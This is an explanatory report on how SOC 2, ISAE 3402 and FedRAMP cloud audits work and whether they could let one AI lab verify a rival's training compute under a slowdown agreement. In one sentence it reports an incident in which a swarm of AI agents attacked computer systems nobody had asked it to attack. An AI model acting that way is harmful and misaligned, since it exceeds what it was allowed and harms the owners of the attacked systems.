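# Independent Audits of Cloud Providers and Whether They Could Verify AI Compute Use

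## What would rival AI labs want a cloud provider to state?

Cloud providers rent out computing power from their own data centers. Customers cannot inspect those data centers themselves, so for many years independent auditors have examined the providers and reported to the customers, without any customer seeing another's data. The best-known regimes are SOC 2, a reporting format of the American accounting profession; ISAE 3402, an international standard for reports on companies that run services for others; and FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services. AI developers have become very large customers of the same providers. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that development should slow down, which suggested another use for these audits. One AI company might rely on a cloud provider's audited statement about how much computing power a competitor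 used.

Suppose two AI labs, A and B, agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, usually a multiplication or an addition, and developers measure training compute by the total number of these operations. A rents 30,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 for 90 days from H, a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers are companies that run cloud data centers at the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. H has 500,000 such chips and trains its own models on some of them. B wants to know whether A is keeping the agreement. A is the subject lab, whose cloud use is in question, and B is the relying lab, which will base its own decisions on the answer. B would like a compute statement from H, which is a written claim about the computing power that A rented or used in a given period.

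H knows a good deal about A's compute use because it has to bill A. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the data that large and small providers collect on their customers. For billing, providers already record which hardware a customer requested and how many hours the customer used it. The paper judged it highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter those records to avoid monitoring. The chip-hour, which is one AI chip available to a customer for one hour, is the unit closest to the bill. A's rental of 30,000 chips for 90 days, at 24 hours a day, comes to 64.8 million chip-hours. Providers also monitor power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep the service healthy. They typically design their systems so that they cannot inspect a customer's code or data.

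The bill alone does not show whether A stayed within the agreed limit. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, so 30,000 of them running at that peak for 90 days would perform about 2.3 × 10^26 operations, which is over the limit. Training jobs usually run well below peak, and at 40 percent of it the total would be about 0.9 × 10^26, just under the limit.

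B has far less information. It can read A's announcements and, if A is about to list its shares, find the dollar value of A's cloud contracts. It cannot see A's account at H.

Suppose H writes to B that A stayed within the limit. B has reasons to doubt the letter. A is H's customer, and H may lose other customers if it exposes A. H also competes with both labs and has not signed any agreement, so its own models gain on theirs for as long as A and B hold back. A reassuring letter, true or false, prolongs that. H could also benefit from a false accusation if it damaged A's reputation. And H might be honest but wrong, because A could have rented more chips through a subsidiary that nobody at H had linked to the main account.

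A has its own worries about H. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that its cloud suppliers also compete with it. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the company wrote that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements. A lab in that position will want any statement to a rival to reveal as little as possible.

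### Three parties and two kinds of attestation

Accountants have an established process, called assurance, for checking a claim that its reader has reason to doubt. Here, H makes the claim, an accounting firm checks it independently, and B relies on it. The firm judges the claim against agreed criteria, which would have to define, for instance, what counts as "used". Its signed report is called an attestation. B still has to trust the firm and the professional rules that bind it, but does not have to take H's word.

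The customer ordinarily relies on a cloud audit report, but here the customer, A, is the party B wants to check.

Engineers use "attestation" to mean hardware attestation, a cryptographically signed message from a chip about its identity and the software it runs. No accountant takes part in it. The two senses are easy to confuse because writers on AI verification use "attest" for both. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, does list human-led audits separately from hardware mechanisms. It says that audits need some access and trust, and that hardware mechanisms are most attractive where the parties cannot agree on an auditor. In this report, "attestation" alone means the accountant's kind, and the chip's message is called "hardware attestation".

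### Four possible statements, from easiest to hardest

The UN board included the amount of compute and its allocation among the properties that outsiders could verify now or in the near future. Claims about these two properties vary widely in how hard they are to verify, and H could attest to at least four of them.

The easiest statement to provide is how much capacity A rented, such as 30,000 H100-class chips at H between January 1 and March 31. Contracts and bills are enough to support it. B can use it to calculate the most computing A could have done at H. If A had rented fewer than about 13,000 chips for those 90 days, that maximum would have been below 10^26 operations, and B would have needed no further evidence about H's data centers. With 30,000 chips, the maximum is more than twice the limit, so B can't tell from this statement whether A exceeded it. The statement may also greatly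 overstate what A did, since large customers promise to pay for capacity that they may leave idle. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reported that Anthropic owes its three main providers at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

A statement of chip-hours used excludes idle time. H might write that A's jobs occupied 51 million of the 64.8 million chip-hours, which would lower B's ceiling to about 1.8 × 10^26. This figure depends on how the criteria define "used". A chip that A keeps spare in case another fails is available to A and billed to it, but does no training. A chip waiting for data is harder to classify. Heim and colleagues found that every provider has the billed hours, but only some collect readings of how busy each chip is, so fewer providers could sign the statement today under a stricter definition.

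B most wants H to state that no single training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, which matches the agreement almost word for word. Because this is a negative claim about everything A did at H, it depends on completeness, meaning that nothing that belongs in the record has been left out. H would have to find all of A's accounts among 500,000 chips, sort the chip-hours into separate jobs, tell training from inference (running finished models for users), and estimate the operations in each training job. Heim and colleagues thought the sorting was probably feasible for large workloads and the estimating was feasible, though they noted that customers could disguise their jobs with some loss of performance.

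Even a perfect record at H would not cover training at other providers. A could train a model at H up to 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP, save it, and train it for another 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP at a different provider. Each provider could then truthfully sign a statement that it hosted no run above the limit, although the model's total was 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A and B can write their agreement to count all the compute used to train a model, but then no single provider can confirm that A has complied.

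The hardest statement concerns the share of A's compute that went to research. A and B do not need it for their current agreement, but a more ambitious pact would require it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the main advocate of disclosing this share. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving outside customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. Lifland calls this VCAD. He argues, with medium confidence, for looking beyond training runs, because a lab that only delays its runs accumulates improvements to its methods in the meantime and then progresses in a burst when it resumes training.

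H is badly placed to make this statement. It might recognize a large training run by its power draw and network traffic, but these don't show what a job is for. The same model answering the same kind of question may serve a paying customer at noon and A's own researchers an hour later, and only A's internal records would distinguish the two. H also can't see how A uses compute hosted elsewhere. Suppose A runs 100,000 chips, 30,000 of them at H, and H can establish that 20 percent of the chips it hosts, or 6,000, did research. The other 70,000 could have done no research or only research, so the true share lies anywhere between 6 and 76 percent. Lifland mentions a 10 percent cap as an example of a rule that labs might adopt, and H's figure could not show whether A had met it. He says an auditor would need to confirm both how the compute in view is allocated and that there is no other compute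 out of view.

### Who rents from whom

How much a single provider can state depends on how labs buy compute. Anthropic, the best-documented buyer, buys from several providers. According to Sean, it has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Forlini adds deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. All four suppliers are rivals in some way, including SpaceX, which also has an AI business, and the three cloud companies own stakes in Anthropic. Anthropic has built software that assigns its workloads to different chips across these providers, including Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and processors from Nvidia and AMD. These chips do different amounts of computing in an hour, so B could not simply add up the chip-hours from several compute statements.

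Anthropic is also starting to lease data centers that partners will manage for it. The agreements are worth $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and Anthropic expects these data centers to take a growing share of its spending on compute. Hyperscalers' bills to Anthropic would not cover the chips in them.

Less is publicly known about OpenAI. Heim and colleagues named Microsoft as its partner in 2024, but OpenAI has put off going public in 2026, and there is no public prospectus showing its current suppliers. *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦*, a Chinese-language report by 董, put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined commitments for rented cloud servers at more than $1 trillion. It also described OpenAI's talks to lease a planned 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, so both companies seem to be moving toward leasing their own sites. According to the report, Anthropic's leased sites will remain much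 smaller than its rented cloud capacity for the foreseeable future.

Google and Meta train models in their own data centers, as do ByteDance and Alibaba in China, so their rivals have no outside cloud provider to ask. Heim and colleagues wanted rules for compute providers to cover such internal use, so that a company could not escape them by failing to list itself as a customer. In an audit between rivals, a company that runs its own data centers would be making statements about its own compute use, with no separate provider to confirm them. The case of A, B and H therefore fits Anthropic and OpenAI much better than it fits Google.

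### Why verification became a practical question in 2026

Until 2026, most of this would have been hypothetical. In July of that year, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI research may soon be largely automated and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can control them. They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

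Anthropic's chief executive followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and cited a recent incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. His plan began with embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same access as employees, which he called the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Companies in democracies would coordinate next, and then governments. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would do the same. Musk also agreed that development should slow. The ABC News article listed the obstacles as profit, competition at home and with China, and resistance from President Trump.

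By the end of the month, Trump had nonetheless signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include auditing and speed limits on AI that improves itself (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

A lab that keeps a promise to slow down could fall behind a rival that secretly breaks the same promise, so it needs evidence about what the others are doing. Evaluators embedded in each lab supply some of this evidence, but they may never learn of a cloud account that the lab doesn't mention. H has a record of that account because it bills for its use.

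## How do SOC 2 and ISAE 3402 audits work?

H's billing records would help B only if B had a reason to believe them. Customers of ordinary service companies have long had a similar problem. A company that outsources its payroll is still responsible for the figures in its accounts, so its auditor needs to know whether the payroll processor calculates wages and taxes correctly. So that each customer's auditor doesn't have to inspect the processor separately, the processor hires one accounting firm, called the service auditor, to examine its controls and report to all of its customers. A control is a procedure or mechanism meant to keep a system working as promised, such as a regular review of who has access to it.

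Cloud providers use the same arrangement for data security. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the US rules for this work, once had a well-established report only for controls that affect customers' financial statements. *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), a Journal of Accountancy article by the chair of an AICPA task force, says customers often asked for reports on other controls. The AICPA responded with three kinds of report: SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3.

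### The main standards and reports

SOC 1 kept the older purpose of covering controls that matter to customers' financial reporting. Its international equivalent is ISAE 3402, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose *Staff Overview* describes the standard's subject in almost the same terms. One audit can satisfy both. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers its SOC 1 report to customers who need one under ISAE 3402, according to its audit guide, *SOC*. Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 1 Type 2* describes the same practice for the company's cloud, Azure.

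SOC 2 covers security and related matters, whether or not they affect financial reporting. SOC 3 is a short version of SOC 2 for the public. ISAE 3000 is the general international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements. An auditor working under ISAE 3402 must also follow ISAE 3000. For controls unrelated to financial reporting, an auditor using the international standards follows only ISAE 3000.

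| Report or standard | Subject | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls relevant to customers' financial reporting | The provider, its customers and their auditors |
| ISAE 3402 | The same, under international rules | Customers and their auditors |
| SOC 2 | Controls for security and up to four related categories | The provider and others who know enough about its system |
| SOC 3 | The same categories as SOC 2, in less detail | Anyone |
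| ISAE 3000 | General rules for assurance other than on past financial statements | Depends on the engagement |

All SOC reports and ISAE 3402 reports concern the provider's controls. ISAE 3402, whose full text appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), expressly excludes reports on "a user entity's transactions or balances maintained by a service organization" (a user entity is a customer). H's compute statement about A would be roughly that kind of report, so the auditor would need another standard for it, though many of the same methods would still be useful.

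### Setting the scope

Suppose H wants a SOC 2 report. Its management decides which services, data centers and dates the report will cover, and whether it will be Type 1 or Type 2. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. A new service has no operating record to test, so it may start with Type 1. AWS did this for its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026 (heise, *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications*, 2026). A Type 1 report would be of little use to B, because A could exceed the limit on any other day. So suppose H chooses a Type 2 report for the year from October 1 to September 30.

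H must also choose its criteria, which the AICPA groups into five categories. Security is required and the other four are optional (Oyler 2022, *What is SOC 2?*). Availability is about whether the service runs as promised. Confidentiality is about protecting sensitive information, and privacy is about handling personal data. Processing integrity is about whether the system processes data without accidental or unexplained errors.

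Processing integrity is the category closest to B's concern, which is whether H's meters and billing software count A's chip-hours correctly. Large providers often leave it out. Google's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3 Report* (2019) and Oracle's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3)* (2024) cover security, availability and confidentiality. Amazon Web Services' *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024) covers those three and privacy. Google did include its Cloud Billing API among the services in scope, so its auditor gave an opinion on the controls that kept that billing interface secure and available, but not on whether customers' bills were right.

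The Journal of Accountancy article describes planning, testing and reporting as similar for SOC 1 and SOC 2, so the more detailed steps in ISAE 3402 are a good guide to both. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor must refuse an engagement whose scope is so limited that the report is unlikely to be useful to customers and their auditors. If H asks to change the scope partway through, it needs a reasonable justification, and wanting to avoid a bad opinion on one subject doesn't count.

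### The description and management's assertion

H next writes a description of its system, including the buildings, hardware, software, staff, procedures and data behind the service. The AICPA has separate criteria for judging this description. H is writing for many customers, so it doesn't have to include everything a particular customer might want to know, but it may not omit or distort information relevant to the scope.

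The description also lists H's promises to customers and the controls that support them. For example, H might promise that only authorized employees can get into the systems that run customers' machines. To keep this promise, H requires a manager to approve each employee's request before granting access.

H's management then signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls were suitably designed and worked throughout the year. The auditor judges that assertion. H needs its own grounds for making it, such as regular internal monitoring, and cannot rely on the auditor's results. If H refuses to provide the assertion after the work has begun, ISAE 3402 requires the auditor to withdraw, unless the law forbids withdrawal.

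The assertion would have some value to B even before the auditor tested anything, because a manager at H who knew the controls had failed would have to put a false claim in writing and defend it to an outside firm.

### Testing the controls

An auditor has four main ways to test whether managers approve access requests. The easiest is inquiry, which means asking the managers what they do, but ISAE 3402 does not allow the auditor to rely on inquiry alone. Observation means watching a manager handle a request, although people may take more care when watched. Inspection means reading the records of past requests to see who approved them and when. Reperformance means repeating the check independently, for instance by comparing the date each employee gained access with the date of the approval.

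These tests have to establish how H applied the control, how consistently, and who or what applied it. They may also have to cover other controls that this one depends on. For example, if H uses a software tool to list the year's access requests, a fault in the tool could leave some requests off the list, so the auditor would have to decide whether to test the tool as well.

H must give the auditor all the relevant information it knows of and unrestricted access to the staff the auditor needs to question. Near the end of the audit, H signs a letter confirming that it has done so and has disclosed any fraud, broken rules or failed controls it knows about that could affect customers. The auditor may use some work by H's internal auditors after checking its quality. In a Type 2 report, the auditor must disclose where internal auditors helped test controls, so B could learn that some of the evidence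 came from H's own employees.

Good results last year do not allow the auditor to test less this year. Oyler, whose firm sells these audits, says the main stage of testing takes two to six weeks for most clients. AWS usually issues its reports nine or ten weeks after the period ends. On that schedule, a control failure on the first day of H's year might not appear in a report for about 14 months. Providers shorten the wait by issuing overlapping reports. AWS publishes SOC 2 reports twice a year, each covering the previous 12 months, and Google Cloud's *SOC 3* sets out a quarterly schedule for its main SOC 3 reports. AWS also issues a monthly "bridge letter" about the time since its last report.

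### What a sample of 25 can show

Suppose H's managers handle 10,000 access requests during the year. The auditor picks 25 at random to check. Under ISAE 3402, every request must have a chance of selection. If H has lost the record of a selected request and the auditor can't check it another way, that request counts as a failure.

Now suppose that the control fails 5 percent of the time, so 500 employees gained access without approval. Each request that the auditor picks has a 95 percent chance of being in order. The chance that all 25 are in order is 0.95 multiplied by itself 25 times, or 0.95^25, which is about 28 percent. The auditor would therefore have more than a one in four chance of finding nothing wrong. A larger sample reduces the risk considerably:

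| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 25 items | Chance of no failures in 60 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% |

A clean sample of 25 is good evidence that the control's failure rate is below 20 percent, but weak evidence that it is below 1 or 2 percent. Repeating the audit the next year strengthens the evidence. If the control failed 5 percent of the time in both years, the chance of two clean samples of 25 would be about 8 percent.

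Rare events are much harder to catch. If only one of the 10,000 requests lacked approval, a sample of 25 would have a 0.25 percent chance of including it. B's worry about A may involve such a rare event, since a single account that H failed to link to A could hide a large training run. If that account is missing from the list the auditor samples from, the auditor cannot pick it.

Auditors can also use evidence other than samples. If H's software automatically blocks anyone without an approval, the auditor can test the blocking rule and check that nobody changed it during the year. This can be much more informative than checking a sample of 25 past requests. H may also have a second control that catches mistakes in the first, such as a monthly review of everyone with access. The 28 percent chance of missing the problem in one sample is therefore not the chance that the auditor's whole opinion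 is wrong.

Auditors call the result "reasonable assurance", which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. The auditing standards do not attach a percentage to it. In a SOC 2 examination, the term applies at two levels. H claims that its controls gave reasonable assurance that it kept its promises, and the auditor obtains reasonable assurance that this claim is fair. H could therefore break a promise even if its controls were sound by this standard and the auditor made no mistake.

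### Exceptions and opinions

If one of the 25 employees had no approval, the auditor has found an exception, which ISAE 3402 calls a deviation, and must investigate its nature and cause. A few exceptions may fall within the rate the auditor expected and considers acceptable. Otherwise, the auditor may test more requests, look for another control that serves the same purpose, or conclude that the control did not work. The auditor may dismiss an exception as a one-off only in "extremely rare" circumstances, and only with strong evidence that the other requests don't have the same problem.

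A Type 2 report describes the auditor's tests and their results. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor must list every exception, even when the control still achieved its purpose, because one that seems minor to the auditor could matter to a particular customer. But the auditor has to report the sample size only for tests that found exceptions. For other tests, the report must say whether the auditor checked all the items or a selection, but it may not say how many were checked. Without that number, the reader can't work out how likely the auditor was to miss a problem.

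The auditor then gives one of four kinds of opinion:

- An unqualified opinion means that H's description and controls met the criteria in all material respects. Materiality is the size of error below which an auditor does not treat a statement as wrong. For controls, it depends on how often they failed and why.
- A qualified opinion means that they met the criteria except for a problem that the auditor names, such as the missing approvals.
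- An adverse opinion means that the problems were so serious and widespread that H's claim as a whole was not fair.
- A disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion.

Oyler points out that nobody formally "fails" a SOC 2 examination, so a reader has to check the opinion and the exceptions rather than rely on the report's existence. An auditor may also disclaim an opinion because of a limit on the scope of the work, as in the AICPA's *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*. If H refused to open some of its records about A, B would learn from a disclaimer that the auditor could not finish the job, but not what the records contained.

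### One auditor and one report for every customer

The auditor may see records that name many of H's customers, but the report doesn't need to name them. For example, the auditor might report inspecting a sample of access requests and finding one without approval, but not identify the customer whose machines the employee could reach. If A and B both rent from H, they receive the same report, and neither learns anything about the other.

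This works partly because the auditor keeps what it sees confidential and partly because the report covers H's procedures. A compute statement would still need an auditor who can keep secrets, but the statement would cover A's own use of H's chips. Some information about A would have to reach B, so the parties would have to agree in advance on how much.

Rival providers already trust the same accounting firm with information about their controls. Ernst & Young performs AWS's SOC audits, and Google Cloud lists it as one of its auditors. The ethics code behind ISAE 3402 requires the auditor to be independent of the provider, but not of every customer, so H's auditor could also audit A's accounts, or B's. That is acceptable for an ordinary SOC report, which doesn't examine the customers. In a dispute about A's compute use, B would have good reason to ask that the auditor be independent of A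 too.

### Who may read the report

SOC 2 reports are not open to the public. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* lists the intended readers as the provider's management and other parties who know enough about the system to understand the report. These parties can include customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators. SOC 1 reports are intended only for management, customers and the customers' auditors.

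The restriction is partly for confidentiality, but the Journal of Accountancy article justifies it by the risk that readers will misunderstand the report. For instance, someone who does not know how H divides the work with its customers might think a clean opinion covers things H never promised to do.

Providers also add legal restrictions. AWS requires a non-disclosure agreement before anyone reads its SOC 1 or SOC 2 report. The business software company Salesforce offers AWS's SOC 2 report on its website, where the *SOC 2 Report* page requires readers to accept AWS's confidentiality terms on behalf of their employers. OneTrust, which makes compliance software, begins its SOC 2 report with a notice that distinguishes the "specified users" for whom the report is intended from everyone else.

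B, as a competitor of one of H's customers, does not clearly belong to any of these groups. It might qualify if it also rented from H, but it would receive only the standard report on H's controls. For B to receive a compute statement, H and the auditor would have to agree to name it as an intended reader. B would also need to know enough about H's system to understand the figures, including what H counts as a chip-hour.

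### Customers' own controls

Some of H's promises depend on what its customers do. H may promise that only A's authorized employees can use A's account, but H doesn't know when one of them leaves the company, so A has to remove that person's access. The standards call such tasks complementary user entity controls, and H's description must list them where they are necessary.

The service auditor does not test the customers' controls. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor must state this in the report, and must add that the provider's controls can achieve their purpose only if the customers' controls also work. The provider's assertion can carry the same condition. For example, the management of ANS, a British cloud company, asserted in a SOC 2 Type 2 report that the company's controls met its commitments from August 2024 to July 2025, provided that its customers' and subcontractors' controls also worked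 throughout that period (ANS, 2025).

An ordinary customer can accept this condition because it can check its own controls, but B cannot check A's. Suppose H's statement relied on A to label each of A's jobs as training or inference. The auditor could confirm that H had recorded the labels accurately even if A had labeled a training run as inference. A compute statement therefore could not rely on A's controls unless the auditor tested them too.

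### Subcontractors

H may also depend on other companies. Suppose 5,000 of the 30,000 chips A rents from H are in a building that another company owns and guards. H has two ways to deal with this company in its report. The first is the inclusive method, in which H's description covers the building company's controls and the auditor tests them along with H's own. ISAE 3402 notes that this is generally feasible only if the two companies are related or their contract provides for it.

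Under the carve-out method, H describes what the building company does but leaves that company's controls out of the report, and the auditor does not test them. H's supervision of the company, such as reading its SOC 2 report each year, stays in scope. A customer who wants to know about the guards and locks has to obtain the building company's own report, which may carve out another company.

Customers can follow such a chain if each company's report covers the controls that the others leave out. Gaps would matter more in a compute statement. If H carved out the building and everything in it, the statement would miss a sixth of A's chips at H. Even if H counted the chips itself, a carve-out might mean that nobody tested the controls on who could add, remove or reconnect machines at that site.

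### Two public reports from large providers

SOC 3 reports are public, so they show what a provider and its auditor are willing to state openly. Google's 2019 report covers November 1, 2018 to October 31, 2019. It includes an assertion signed in Google's name and a letter from Ernst & Young in San Jose, both dated December 18, 2019. The services in scope include Compute Engine, where customers can rent machines with AI chips. Some services, marked with an asterisk, were in scope only from May 2019, so the auditor's opinion covered only half of the period for them.

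Ernst & Young's one-sentence opinion concludes that Google's controls "were effective throughout the period" and gave reasonable assurance that Google had met its main commitments under the chosen criteria. The rest of the letter explains who was responsible for what and describes the limits of the work. It says controls may not prevent or detect every error, for instance because of flaws in a manufacturer's components, a control failure at a vendor, or a persistent attacker with enough resources. It also warns that controls that worked during the period may not keep working afterward.

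A customer would need the full SOC 2 report to find out which controls Ernst & Young tested, how it tested them and what exceptions it found, because the public letter includes none of this. The opinion also does not cover how many chips Google had, how much any customer used or whether the bills were correct.

Amazon Web Services issued a similar report covering October 1, 2023 to September 30, 2024. The assertion ends with "Amazon Web Services Management" and doesn't name a person. The services in scope include EC2, which rents out machines, and Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from Amazon and other companies, but the report's controls do not cover the models themselves. The report also lists the data center regions in scope, two of which came into scope only on February 15, 2024. Anyone relying on the report for a particular service in a particular region would have to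 check both lists and the dates.

AWS has continued to add services since then, and its SOC reports for the year to March 31, 2026 cover 188 services (Bajwa, Jain and Murphy, 2026, *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available*).

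## What does FedRAMP add to a private audit?

H largely decides what its SOC 2 report will cover, but when the US government is the customer, the government decides what is covered. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets the security requirements that cloud services must meet before federal agencies use them. According to *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the White House budget office created the program in 2011, partly to stop agencies from duplicating each other's checks. The General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, runs it, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022.

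FedRAMP is replacing its original process, which it calls Rev5 after the fifth revision of the government's catalog of security controls. The new process, 20x, relies much more on automated checks. Both follow the same rules, which FedRAMP released in June 2026. In *Propelling Change* (2026), FedRAMP announced that it will take no new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027.

The rules also changed some names. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, FedRAMP now grants a "certification" instead of an "authorization" to avoid confusion with the separate approval that each agency gives. The firms that test cloud services for the program, long called third-party assessment organizations (3PAOs), are now "independent assessors".

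### How an agency approves a cloud service

Suppose a federal agency wants to run a benefits system on H's machines under Rev5. The agency first judges how much a security failure could harm its work, its assets and the people it serves, and uses that judgment to set the system's impact level at low, moderate or high. Each level has a baseline, a minimum list of controls from SP 800-53, a catalog by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For example, every baseline includes an inventory of the system's components. The high baseline adds non-repudiation, which means keeping evidence that stops people from later denying what they did.

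H can leave processing integrity out of a SOC 2 report, but it can't drop a FedRAMP baseline control just because it is inconvenient. The required inventory comes closest to addressing B's worry about completeness, but it lists H's equipment and software, not which customer used them.

H then writes a security plan, which defines the system's boundary and describes how H carries out each control. The plan serves much the same purpose as the description in a SOC 2 report. H hires a 3PAO, which sets out its tests in an assessment plan, performs them and writes an assessment report.

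Some weaknesses usually remain. H lists them in a "plan of action and milestones", with a remedy and a deadline for each. For example, H might commit to replacing outdated software on 12 servers by March 31. A SOC 2 report also discloses exceptions, but the auditor does not hold H to a schedule for fixing them.

An agency official reads all this and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. If so, the official signs a letter called an authorization to operate. Under the certification rules of FedRAMP (2026), a provider that applies with an agency sponsor needs this letter before FedRAMP will certify the service.

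SOC 2 has no such step, because each customer reads the report and draws its own conclusion in private. The letter makes one named person answerable for accepting the risk. That person may still accept too much risk. For example, *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reported that the government approved a Microsoft product although the company could not fully explain how it protected sensitive data.

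### Monitoring and reuse

After approval, a provider in Class B, C or D (the 2026 names for low, moderate and high) still needs an independent assessment every year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) lists the Rev5 controls that assessors must test each year and requires them to cover all the others at least once every three years. The next assessment must include any control that failed.

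Between assessments, H has to keep its customers informed. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a quarterly report in which the provider lists its accepted vulnerabilities, its major changes, any security incidents it has reported and every agency that uses the service directly. H must give 30 business days' notice before starting a change that could create substantial new risks. If an incident affects the confidentiality or integrity of federal data, H has between 15 minutes and one business day to make a first report, depending on the severity and the class of service.

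This is much faster than the SOC 2 cycle. But H writes these reports itself, so an agency depends on H's honesty until the next assessment.

A second agency can use H without commissioning the same tests again. Its own official reads the existing documents and signs a separate letter. GAO quotes the program's slogan for this, "do once, use many times". From July 2019 to April 2023, the number of authorizations at 24 major agencies rose by about 60 percent.

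The savings from reuse are harder to show. The agencies and providers that GAO questioned estimated the cost of an authorization at anywhere from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, and few had records of what they spent. In July 2026, FedRAMP also stopped publishing figures on how often agencies reuse each authorization (FedRAMP, 2026).

### Who may assess, and who pays

FedRAMP accepts assessments only from firms it recognizes. Its rules for assessors (FedRAMP, 2026) require accreditation by the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA) and testing in line with ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies. A2LA reviews each firm every year and reassesses it fully every two years. Staff on an assessment must hold the qualifications for their roles, or FedRAMP treats their work as invalid.

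Other rules protect the assessor's independence. A firm that has advised H on a service may not assess the same service for two years. Assessors must report any foreign ownership or influence every year, and any change in it within 48 hours. FedRAMP can revoke its recognition of a firm, and a second revocation is permanent.

Even so, H usually chooses and pays the assessor, just as it would for a SOC 2 report. In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed that providers and assessors disclose the price of assessments. According to FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026), thirty commenters responded, some of whom warned that companies might falsify the numbers, and FedRAMP dropped the proposal. It accepted that the fee is part of a commercial agreement "that does not involve the government".

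A 3PAO therefore has the same reason as a private auditor to keep its client happy. Unlike a private auditor, it also has to satisfy A2LA and FedRAMP, either of which can take away its FedRAMP business. That probably discourages careless work, but it has not made all assessors equally good. Providers complained to GAO that 3PAOs were inconsistent.

### Losing certification

FedRAMP can also take away a provider's certification. In 2025, urgent government messages about compromised Cisco devices failed to reach many cloud providers because nobody was maintaining their inboxes. FedRAMP responded with a quarterly test. In July 2026, providers had a week to answer an email. They answered for 652 services but not for another 10, even after four follow-up messages and attempts to reach them through their customers (FedRAMP, 2026).

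FedRAMP published the names of the 10 services, which included products from Accenture and Forcepoint. It gave the providers until August 4 to submit a plan for fixing the problem, or they would lose their certification the next day. From December 7, 2026, providers must also follow new rules for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that still isn't following them after March 7, 2027.

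The inbox test is a modest requirement, and failing it is weak evidence about a provider's other controls. But the test shows that FedRAMP can check hundreds of services at once and penalize the few that ignore it. Nobody has this power under SOC 2. A provider with a bad report can lose customers, but no office can remove it from a list.

### What 20x changes

FedRAMP (2025) called the traditional review "onerous" and paperwork-based, and built 20x for automation. Under 20x, a provider no longer has to write a narrative about each SP 800-53 control. It works instead from key security indicators, which are short statements of the results it must achieve. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the provider to keep reviewing whether its security training works, and it corresponds to more than ten SP 800-53 controls. Others cover logging changes, restricting network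 traffic and automating account management.

The provider has considerable freedom in how it achieves each result. This makes 20x a little more like SOC 2, where the provider also designs its own controls. But the government still writes the indicators, and the provider must show that it meets them, preferably with software that checks continuously. It submits much of its evidence as machine-readable data, and it must have checked the whole package itself within the previous seven days.

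The number of automated checks depends on the class of service. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, counted the certifications in early November:

| Class | Old impact level | Automated checks for each indicator | 20x certifications, November 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry class) | Optional | 7 full |
| B | Low | At least 1 recommended | 12 pilot |
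| C | Moderate | At least 2 required | 1 full, about 14 pilot |
| D | High | At least 4 required | None |

Automation can catch the rare failures that a small sample usually misses. Software that compares every employee's access with the approvals on file would find even one employee without approval, if the list of employees with access is complete.

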